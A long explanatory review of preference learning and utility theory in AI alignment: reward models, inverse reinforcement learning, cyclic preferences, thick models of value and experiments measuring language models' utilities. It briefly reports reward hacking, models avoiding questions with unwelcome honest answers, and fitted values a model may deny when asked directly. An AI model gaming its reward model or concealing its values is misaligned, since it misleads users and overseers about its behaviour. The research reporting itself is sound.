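Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour rather than from comparisons. An AI system watches what someone does and infers the reward function she is pursuing. It usually assumes that she is noisily rational. In the version that Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe as the most common, the probability that she makes choice c is proportional to

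e^(β × EU(c))

where EU(c) is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always takes the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the utilities multiplied by β.

The formula also implies that a new option never changes the odds between the old ones. If a man picks tea and coffee equally often, then under the formula a second pot of the same coffee should reduce his tea drinking from half of mornings to a third, but hardly anyone behaves like that.

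### The best fit to a cycle

Suppose people compare three answers, each pair equally often, and 70% prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each answer wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, so it wins half overall. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores always predict each answer's total number of wins correctly. Here only equal scores do that, so the model predicts a 50% split for every pair, even though people split 70 to 30 on each one.

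*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that this kind of training finds the formula's closest match to the observed preferences, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. The result therefore depends on which pairs the engineers ask people to compare. If nobody had compared C with A, the model would fit the other two pairs perfectly, with a gap of 0.85 for each. It would then predict that 84% of people prefer A to C, when only 30% do.

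Pukdee and colleagues also show that the formula fits exactly if the preferred and rejected answers come from independent sources, as when one program writes good answers and another writes bad ones. An answer's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often the first program produces it than the second. A laboratory can therefore guarantee a perfect fit by making its data this way, which is a reason not to treat a good fit as evidence that people have utility functions.

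A cycle in pooled data doesn't show that any one person's preferences are cyclic, because people with different transitive rankings can produce one together, as they did for Jim's adviser. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers a similar explanation for cycles in language models' choices. But disagreement between people can't fully explain a cycle in which each majority is 70%. Someone with a transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, while the average person agrees with 2.1. If everyone answered without error, at least one person in ten would need to have cyclic preferences.

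Disagreement among users causes trouble even without cycles. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rank three answers ABC and the other half CBA. Every pairwise comparison is a tie, so all three answers get the same score. The same thing happens if half rank them ACB and the other half BCA. But B is the natural compromise for the first set of users and C for the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices can't identify such groups and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

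It is unclear how often people's judgements of answers cycle. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), language models acting as judges violated transitivity at rates from 4.7% to 15.3%, but these figures don't show how often people would. Since the evidence for cycles in individuals' choices between gambles is weak, differences between people are probably a more serious problem for reward models than cycles.

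### The same behaviour from opposite values

An observer of one person also has to decide which of her choices express her values and which are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the observer can't tell from her behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which contains all her biases and turns her wants into actions, which are all the observer sees.

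Take a man who smokes at every break. Here are four descriptions of him, the first three based on Armstrong and Mindermann's constructions:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| To smoke | He does what he wants most |
| Not to smoke | He does what he wants least |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed list of actions |
| To be healthy | He plans sensibly but gives in to cravings |

All four predict his behaviour perfectly, but an AI system that accepted the first would bring him cigarettes, and one that accepted the second would hide them. Watching him for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even if an observer knows what someone would do in every situation, any reward function fits that behaviour if the planner is chosen to match. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can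 use either theory, but someone who wants to help the smoker has to choose one of the descriptions.

Scientists usually break such ties with Occam's razor, which favours the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description of the man has to generate his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The first three rows come close to that minimum, because a program can construct each one from his actions with a few extra instructions. The fourth row is longer because it also has to separate his lapses from his plans. Even if the right description were found, reversing both the wants and the planner would add almost no length, and the result would describe a man who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

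This part of the argument is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. But a language designed to favour the sensible description would have the answer built into it.

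People do judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are premises about wants or planning that observation alone can't supply. For example, the smoker's friends may assume that if he regrets every cigarette, he didn't really want any of them. That assumption rules out the first row, but it could be wrong about someone who feels regret only because his doctor disapproves.

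Brain data could rule out some planners. In the experiment with monkeys choosing between juices, a weak current made their choices less consistent but didn't change the relative value of the juices. A researcher who knew when the current was on could attribute the extra errors to the monkeys' planning rather than to a change in what they wanted. If scans showed that the smoker's brain assigns cigarettes a high value and then selects the option with the highest value, the second row would be hard to believe.

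Brain data can show which process produced an action, but to say that the process expresses a person's values is still to make a normative assumption. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod had a strong brain signal of wanting, yet few people would say that an assistant should bring them more rods.

### Modelling the mistakes

The most direct way to add such assumptions is to build known biases into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with their biases, including short-sighted planning and discounting the future too steeply at first.

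Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cigarette gives the smoker 4 units of pleasure now and costs him 6 units of health later, and that he halves everything that isn't immediate. When someone offers him a cigarette, it is worth

4 − 0.5 × 6 = +1

so he takes it. The evening before, both the pleasure and the harm lie in the future, and smoking the next day is worth

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1

so he throws away his last packet. If an observer assumed random errors, the man would seem to be almost indifferent to smoking. The model with the bias explains both actions with one set of wants, in which the harm outweighs the pleasure. It does so by treating the halving as a mistake, though a man who said that he simply cares more about today would deny that it is one.

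Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of biases may leave out important ones. An AI system could instead learn people's biases along with their preferences, but without limits on what counts as a bias, it would face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and computing power. A habit, for example, saves the time and effort of planning. This assumption limits the possible planners. It rules out one that deliberately does what the person wants least, because doing so saves no effort. It also gives more weight to decisions that people have thought about for longer.

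Armstrong and Mindermann had already raised two doubts about this kind of approach. They considered it extremely difficult in practice, and they thought that explaining biases as optimal for some ancestral environment assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second doubt doesn't apply to every version, because a person can use limited time well while pursuing goals that don't help spread her genes. But resource rationality doesn't explain every error, such as those of the students whose Allais choices changed when a table had an extra column, since responding to the column saved them very little effort.

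Prospect theory also inspired Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for training language models that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024. It learns from single answers that people have marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between answers. For each answer, the method calculates an implied reward from how much more likely the model has become to give it. It then compares that reward with a reference point, which is roughly the average reward for the model's current answers. Changes in reward matter less the further they are from the reference point, and engineers can give bad answers more weight than good ones, as a loss-averse person would.

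Its developers reported that it matched or beat methods trained on comparisons, in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are also much easier to collect than comparisons. But the method's success in training models doesn't confirm the psychology behind it. Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, and someone rating an answer isn't choosing between gambles. The method also leaves out the theory's probability weights. It still gives each answer to a question a single implied reward, so it can't represent a cycle of preferences either.

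### Putting answers on a circle

A model can represent cycles if it gives each answer more than one number. In the general preference model of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, every answer gets a list of numbers. In the simplest case there are two, which place the answer at a point (x, y) on a plane. The model then replaces the gap between two scores with

s(A over B) = x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B

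and turns s into a probability in the same way as Bradley-Terry. Swapping the answers reverses the sign, as it should. If every answer has the same second number, s depends only on the difference between the first numbers, and the model becomes Bradley-Terry.

To model the 70% cycle, we can place A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The value of s is then 0.87 for A over B, B over C and C over A, so the model predicts 70% each time. Zhang and colleagues report almost perfect accuracy on a dataset of cyclic preferences, where Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing.

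Earlier models could also represent cycles by processing both answers together, but they needed a separate run for every pair. Comparing 100 answers with one another takes 4,950 runs this way. The general preference model processes each answer once, so it needs only 100.

The circle cannot represent a fourth answer, D, that is better than A, B and C. An answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those behind it, and A, B and C are spread all the way around, so no position lets D beat all three. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that more dimensions help, but that any fixed number fails for some cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score to the position on the circle. If D's score is 2 higher than the others', D beats all of them, because its position can reduce that lead by at most 1.

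They tested the three kinds of model on RewardBench 2, which mostly asks a model to pick the best of four answers. These are the average results, with the best version of each:

| | Based on Gemma-2B | Based on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 56.40% | 70.08% |
| Hybrid | 57.63% | 70.95% |

The hybrid does better, but by less than a percentage point on the larger model. Results changed by about as much when Huang and colleagues removed parts of their design. In one version of the larger model, removing a constraint on the circle raised the average by 0.58 points. The benchmark also gives cyclic models few chances to do better, because it scores models on picking out correct answers, and a correct answer should beat all the wrong ones.

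### Training without a best answer

If preferences cycle, there may be no best answer for a chatbot to learn. Game-theoretic training instead looks for a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no rival way beats more than half the time. In the 70% cycle, the chatbot would give each of A, B and C a third of the time. A rival that always gave A would tie with it on average, because A beats B 70% of the time, loses to C 70% of the time and ties with itself.

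Huang and colleagues combined their hybrid with a version of this training that emphasises the ordinary scores at first and gives the cycles more influence later. With preference models based on Gemma-2B, the resulting chatbot had a win rate of 46.8% on a set of difficult prompts, compared with 40.9% for a chatbot trained with Bradley-Terry and a simpler game-theoretic method. They also trained a larger chatbot that started with a win rate of 38.4% on a different benchmark. The Bradley-Terry combination raised this to 48.8% and theirs raised it to 52.2%, so about three-quarters of the improvement did not require modelling cycles. Language models judged all these contests, though Huang and colleagues checked samples of the judgements against people's.

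Even if an AI system can reproduce people's cyclic preferences, perhaps it shouldn't. When experimenters showed people that their choices between gambles were intransitive, most changed them to be transitive. For someone who would make that change, a chatbot that rotates among A, B and C is preserving a mistake. If the cycle comes from three groups of users with different rankings, rotating at least gives each group its favourite some of the time, but it would be better to find out which group a user belongs to.

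### Building a utility function from fragments

Armstrong had helped to identify this problem, and in a 2019 research agenda he proposed to address it by first collecting a person's partial preferences. These are comparisons the person makes in their own mental model of a situation, usually between two imagined outcomes that differ in only a few ways. The woman at the gym has one partial preference for keeping her resolution over breaking it and another for a warm, quiet room over a cold, noisy one, but neither covers the whole decision.

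Armstrong would give these fragments weights, use her preferences about her own preferences to resolve conflicts, and extend the result to situations she has never thought about. This procedure constructs a utility function without requiring her to have had one already. It can therefore start from preferences that violate the axioms, and such violations aren't evidence against it.

The construction involves many choices, and these can change the result. With the earlier numbers (+6 for the resolution, −5 for the unpleasantness of the gym and +1 for the sofa), an equal average gives the gym 0.5, which is less than the sofa's 1, so she should stay at home. If her wish to be someone who keeps resolutions doubles the weight of the resolution, the gym gets 2.3 and she should go. Armstrong sensibly aimed for an adequate result and didn't claim that there is only one right answer. But she would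 need some way to object if an AI system chose weights she disagreed with.

### Interviews and moral graphs

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman ask people about their values directly. Their method, moral graph elicitation, uses Edelman's idea that values are attentional policies adopted for their own sake. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with the question of how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

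If researchers asked people which advice they preferred, the answers would divide along familiar lines, and if they asked for principles, they might get slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice". In the moral graph method, a language model instead interviews each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. Participants then read about someone who moves from one of these values to another in a particular situation, and judge whether the person has become wiser. Each value is a point in the graph, and an arrow leads from one value to another that people consider wiser in that situation.

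In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% of the participants felt that the process represented them well, but people can be satisfied with an interview that failed to find their values. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that when people develop their views in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell their own preferences from suggestions they merely accepted. Using a language model as the interviewer creates the same risk. Because the method covers ways of choosing and not outcomes, it also leaves out wishes like Janet's for her children to have enough to eat, as Edelman's theory does.

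### Thick models of value

Moral graphs are one example of what Edelman and colleagues call thick models of value, which impose some structure on what can count as a value without prescribing which values people should have. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. They want thick models to replace two common ways of representing values.

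One way to model people's preferences is as a ranking. Someone who puts her career before her relationships might be ambitious or giving in to pressure from her family, and the ranking is the same either way. Another way is as plain text, such as an instruction to "be helpful". If a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam, helping could mean giving them, refusing, or explaining the ideas behind the questions, and the instruction doesn't settle which.

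Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to add structure:

- Restrict what a value can be about. A model might include honesty as part of living well but exclude acquiring wealth, which is only a means to something else.
- Require a connection to real life. A rule would count as a norm only if a community actually practises or accepts it.
- Test how well a value serves people. Honesty tends to be useful to many people in many situations, while a passing fashion doesn't.
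- Ask whether one value improves on another. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as part of respect, which also explains when each should take priority.

The last of these would help with the smoker's case. If he came to see quitting as part of looking after his family, a thick model could record that as an improvement by his own standards, but it wouldn't record a new craving as one. A preference model would record both simply as changes in what he chooses.

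These proposals make normative assumptions openly, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires. But anyone who rejects an assumption will also reject the values it produces. A man who grew up poor might insist that becoming rich matters to him for its own sake, and a model that excluded wealth would contradict his own account of his values. The approach also has little evidence so far. Edelman and colleagues describe it as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

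### The critique of preferences

Edelman and colleagues built on a broader criticism in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. In that paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach preferentist and attribute four claims to it: that people approximately maximise a utility function, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI system aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that one aligned with many people should satisfy their combined preferences. They reject all four. They would instead align each AI system with standards suited to its role, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for example, doesn't simply do whatever its user would choose at that moment.

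They also have objections to the first claim that don't depend on people making errors. Reward functions usually assign a number to the present situation and action, so they can't easily represent a promise. Whether the woman is keeping her word to her dead friend depends on what she said years ago, which a reward function can reflect only if someone has included it in the description of the present. A utility function over whole histories can represent the promise, but it still requires her to rank every pair of histories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always do this. Someone might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom, and think that neither is better but that they aren't equally good either.

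They also argue that preferences are too thin to represent values. A preference shows that a reader ranks one film above another but not whether she found it funnier or more truthful, and without the reason an AI system can't tell what she would think of a third film. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages:

1. Evaluate: judge the options separately by each value, such as freedom and security.
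2. Commensurate: weigh these judgements against each other, if possible, in a way that can depend on the context.
3. Decide: choose an action using the resulting ranking, even if it has gaps.

This resembles Worley's model, except that the second stage may leave some options unranked. The first stage also involves more than registering a valence, because judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what someone else is trying to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for concepts like helpfulness, as part of a more structured model of human thought. They don't test the three stages on data.

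### Ninety-four papers

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used utility maximisation in some form. Only 3% gave what the reviewers considered a thick description of values.

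These percentages probably overstate how uniform the field is. The reviewers searched for papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four well-known works. Three of the four have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so papers found this way are likely to use preferences. The search also ended before the recent work on thick models. Some categories were hard to apply. Annotators agreed on whether a paper's idea of values was thin or thick only 52.8% of the time, though they agreed on utility maximisation 84.2% of the time.

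The finding that most papers don't define values is harder to dismiss, since annotators agreed about this in 75% of cases and the search had no obvious bias towards vague papers. But using preference optimisation doesn't commit anyone to the belief that values are individual, static and the product of a maximising utility function, although Smart and colleagues argue that it does. Researchers can use the method as an approximation, just as an engineer can fit a straight line to a curve without believing that the curve is straight.

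### A false model that works

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a very large set of comparisons, makes this defence explicitly. It accepts that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context, but uses Bradley-Terry anyway as a "smooth surrogate" for the untidy data. When comparisons form a cycle that conflicts with a trusted reward model, the project corrects some of them or gives them less weight. Its combination of human and machine labelling agreed with human judgements 93% of the time on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labelling alone.

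Those figures support the method, but they aren't evidence that people's preferences are transitive, because the project removed some of the cycles. Removing a cycle brings the model closer to what people want if the cycle came from careless labelling. But if it came from groups who want different things, removing it favours one group, and the agreement figures wouldn't show which.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also recognise why utility functions are popular. A complete list of a person's comparisons between possible futures would be impossibly long and would hardly help with a choice that wasn't on it. A utility function is compact and applies to new cases. The researchers ask only that its replacements share these advantages, but so far few have matched utility functions in practice. Bradley-Terry models still perform almost as well as the best cyclic models on standard tests, and there are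 hardly any tests for comparing thick models.

How much the false assumption matters depends on how the scores are used. A reward model that misjudges one comparison in ten may be good enough to choose the best of four draft emails. Training a chatbot to maximise the same scores is riskier, because the chatbot can learn to produce the answers that the model overrates. Pukdee and colleagues list this problem, known as reward hacking, as unsolved. A more flexible formula wouldn't remove it, because a chatbot could exploit that formula's errors too.

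## Whether language models' preferences form a utility function

Researchers can measure precisely how often a language model picks one option over another, because they can ask it the same question thousands of times, each in a new conversation with no memory of the others. A person would remember her earlier answers, so her later ones wouldn't be independent. When researchers write that a model "prefers" an option, they usually mean only that the model picks that option more often.

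### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order.

The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the researchers asked about roughly 9,000 of them. They then fitted a random-utility model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the language model picks x over y is

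Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ again turns any number into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the prediction is 84%. If both variances are 2, it drops to 69%.

The researchers tested the fit by using it to predict choices within pairs they had held back. The predictions matched GPT-4o's more frequent choice 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. The researchers also compared each measure with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

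| Property | What they measured | In more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How far choices were from an even split | Further from even |
| Transitivity | How often three outcomes formed a cycle | Less often, below 1% in the largest |
| Fit of a utility function | Accuracy on held-back pairs | Higher (correlation 0.76) |
| Expected utility | Gap between a lottery's utility and the average of its prizes | Smaller (correlation −0.87) |
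| Maximisation | How often a free-form answer named the option with the highest utility | More often (correlation 0.87), above 60% in the largest |

### What a good fit shows

The completeness measure doesn't really test completeness. The axiom allows indifference, which also produces an even split, and a forced choice between "A" and "B" has no option for having no view. GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, whichever was listed first. It picked $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000, so Mazeika and colleagues interpret the constant "A" as indifference. Thornley's test for preferential gaps would raise the $3,000 slightly. If GPT-4o were indifferent, it should pick $3,100 over the car. If it still answered "A" in both orders, its preferences might be incomplete.

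A good fit on the other pairs shows that a single noisy ranking, which is close to an ordinal utility function, predicts most of a model's choices. The theorem also requires preferences between lotteries, so the expected-utility test is the most relevant. The researchers fitted a utility to each lottery in the same way as to any other outcome, then compared that utility with the probability-weighted average of the prizes' utilities. They also tried lotteries whose probabilities the model had to estimate, such as the result of an election.

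The errors shrank but didn't disappear as models became more capable. They are indirect evidence about independence. The average error could be small even if a model showed an Allais pattern, because that pattern depends on slight differences between lotteries. A model could also satisfy all four axioms and still fail the test, because the fitted gaps between outcomes need not match the gaps implied by its choices between gambles. The same is true of the gaps between a reward model's scores.

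The theorem also doesn't describe what happens inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues investigated that separately with linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's internal activity. The probes predicted a small Llama model's choices barely better than chance, but they predicted the choices of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. So the larger model contains information about its own preference ranking, though a probe alone can't show that the model uses it.

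The fitted utilities sometimes conflict with a model's answers. They imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, yet the researchers note that it may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. On Byrnes's definition of a person's values, the denial would count for more than the exchange rate if it were sincere, but it is unclear what sincerity would be in a language model.

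### Option order, wording and the chance to decline

Mazeika and colleagues average each model's answers over both orders of the options, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. They defend this by showing that averaging improves the fit. But averaging would remove the effect of always answering "A" whether that is a meaningless habit or a way of expressing indifference, so the better fit doesn't show which it is.

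They also varied the language, spelling, phrasing and option labels, and placed the questions after long software logs. The utilities stayed highly correlated in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only models they checked this way.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* reports evidence against a single ranking. It tested seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, with questions about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and radioactive isotopes. If a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, a single ranking with equally noisy scores implies that it picks A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

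The random-utility model in *Utility Engineering* allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it could account for some of these violations, but not for an outright cycle. GPT-OSS 20B produced one in a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit. It sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

The paper suggests that a language model contains several consistent rankings and draws on a different one each time it chooses. Assuming several rankings often predicts its choices better than assuming one. However, it took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of American cities, even though those questions have right answers. Those rankings presumably reflect patterns of error, so some of the rankings behind the moral choices may too.

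These experiments also forced the models to choose. *Social Priors* (2026) instead describes a test in which a model picks one of two tasks or opts out. Opting out has a utility of zero by definition, so a negative utility means that the model would rather opt out than do the task. A forced choice between two tasks can't show whether the model finds both attractive or would decline both.

### Small improvements

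Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices respond sensibly to small changes in the outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checking the versions, they kept 100 sets of seven and had models choose between every version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. If a model prefers an outcome to a statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome, so the share of times it chooses the outcome over a given statement should never fall as the versions improve.

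Across 16 model configurations, that share rose or stayed level at every step up the ladder in only 59.5% of cases. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could tell which versions were better.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
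| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Letting the model reason before it answered helped in most of these cases, though not with GLM-4.5. GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with scale. But developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so comparing models by size isn't a reliable test of that claim.

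The test is deliberately strict, because a ladder fails if the share drops at any of its six steps, even by one answer in twenty. If drops at different steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean the share held steady or rose at about 92% of individual steps. Ajayi and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with a utility function that predicts most choices between very different outcomes. The models are less reliable when the differences are small, particularly on religion and personal freedom.

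### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models don't receive the objects they say they prefer, such as a kayak. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, carry out their choices. The models chose between two questions to answer or two professional tasks to begin.

More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices between questions (a correlation of −0.67). Part of the trend came from weaker models that tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position. Without six of these models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For the professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues reply that choices driven by position are incoherent too. That is reasonable if the question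 is whether a utility function fits, but some of the apparent growth in coherence may only be a decline in position bias.

Some of the preferences are surprising. The models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as alphabetising words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers the asker wouldn't want to hear. The researchers estimated that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. Developers presumably didn't intend either pattern.

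Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first repeated the forced-choice method with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other language models compared the entries without seeing the prompts.

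| Change to the prompt | How often the judges preferred the result |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of none | 40.5% |

The models did better work when prompted to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no detectable difference. If a model had a utility function that covered this situation and gave little weight to avoiding effort, it should have tried harder when winning led to an outcome it ranked higher. Perhaps the models didn't treat the sponsor's promise as real. Yet they did worse work when the outcome was harmful, so they took some account of consequences. Developers train models to avoid helping with harm, which may explain this effect without any general tendency to pursue preferred outcomes.

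Other behaviour does seem to follow preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues found that models' advice about donations matched their preferences, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models persisted for different lengths of time at a task that led to a donation, depending on who would receive the money. So a ranking from forced choices can predict some behaviour, but researchers have to check each kind of behaviour separately.

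### Gambles

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on all four axioms. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied them more often than models that didn't. Qwen3-4B, the reasoning model studied most closely, chose a gamble over a sure amount almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher. It weighted probabilities nearly linearly and showed little loss aversion, so it lacked the distortions that prospect theory uses to explain the Allais paradox. But it almost always avoided bets with unknown odds, as many people do with Ellsberg's urn.

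Earlier work found a similar contrast. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which models that reasoned step by step nearly always chose the gamble with the highest average payoff. When they didn't reason this way, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory captured the choices of Gemma-2-9B. The models that reasoned step by step may just be treating each gamble as an arithmetic problem. If so, their choices would satisfy the axioms, with dollars as the utility, but wouldn't show that the models value money.

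Not every model maximizes average payoff. Wang and colleagues report that Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all the models they tested, though to very different degrees. Risk aversion alone doesn't violate the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

Prompts can also make a model cautious in a way that violates the axioms. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to act afraid, it gave very little weight to even high probabilities of winning. Buchak's function r has the same effect for the cautious ticket holder, whose choices violate independence.

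Even a clear Allais pattern wouldn't show which axiom a model had violated. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) cites Isaac Levi's analysis, in which someone who can't compare all the options may make the Allais choices without violating independence. This is especially relevant to models because most experiments don't offer "incomparable" as an answer.

A utility function still fits newer models' preferences over ordinary outcomes well. But the finding that a lottery's utility approaches the average utility of its prizes still rests on models released by the end of 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated Mazeika and colleagues' lottery test on the models of 2026. Published tests of Allais's own questions on the 2026 models are also hard to find.

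### Something like an evaluative signal

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal representation of how much a model favours an option. They recorded which tasks Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B chose, then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at about 0.87 and 0.94.

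The probe could have been detecting the topic of a task rather than the model's evaluation of it. Two results suggest otherwise:

- If the prompt told the model that it adored cheese, the scores of tasks about cheese changed in step with its choices.
- The probe normally scored harmful tasks below harmless ones, but when the prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the order reversed. A comparison probe, trained on a separate model's encoding of the same text, showed no reversal.

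The researchers then added the pattern the probe had found to Gemma's activity on the words describing one task, and subtracted it from the activity on the words describing the other. Depending on the direction of the change, Gemma picked a given task about 1% or 99% of the time. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect.

This is the closest thing to an evaluative signal yet found in a language model. It occurs before any written deliberation, changes with the context and influences choice, much as valence does in Byrnes's account. But the probe was trained on utilities with an arbitrary zero point, so a low score doesn't show whether the model represents a task as bad or only less good than others. The pattern also separated true statements from false ones, so it may represent something broader than preference.

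Gilg and colleagues found that the same pattern influenced choices under several personas, including ones with very different preferences. They found no sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the personas. If that is right, a utility function fitted to a model's ordinary answers describes the persona it usually adopts, and the same network could produce choices that fit a different function under another persona.

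A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in *Negative Before Positive* (2026), found patterns in the model that correspond to emotional concepts and influence what it writes. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's findings on emotion replicated in two open-weight models, with valence correlations of 0.83 and 0.76. *Negative Before Positive* argues that the Claude study didn't rule out topic detection, since a model that merely recognised the word "rejected" could produce the same signal. Its experiments traced the processing of negative outcomes to early layers and of positive outcomes to middle and late layers.

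Emotion-like patterns can also affect choices between gambles. When Tak and colleagues added a pattern for fear to Qwen3's activity, the model became more cautious but still responded to the size of the payoffs. Adding emotion-like patterns made the model satisfy the axioms slightly less often, and stronger patterns had a larger effect.

None of these experiments shows that a language model feels fear or enjoys a task. A model needs some representation of fear to predict what a frightened character will do next, and that representation could influence its choices whether or not the model feels anything.
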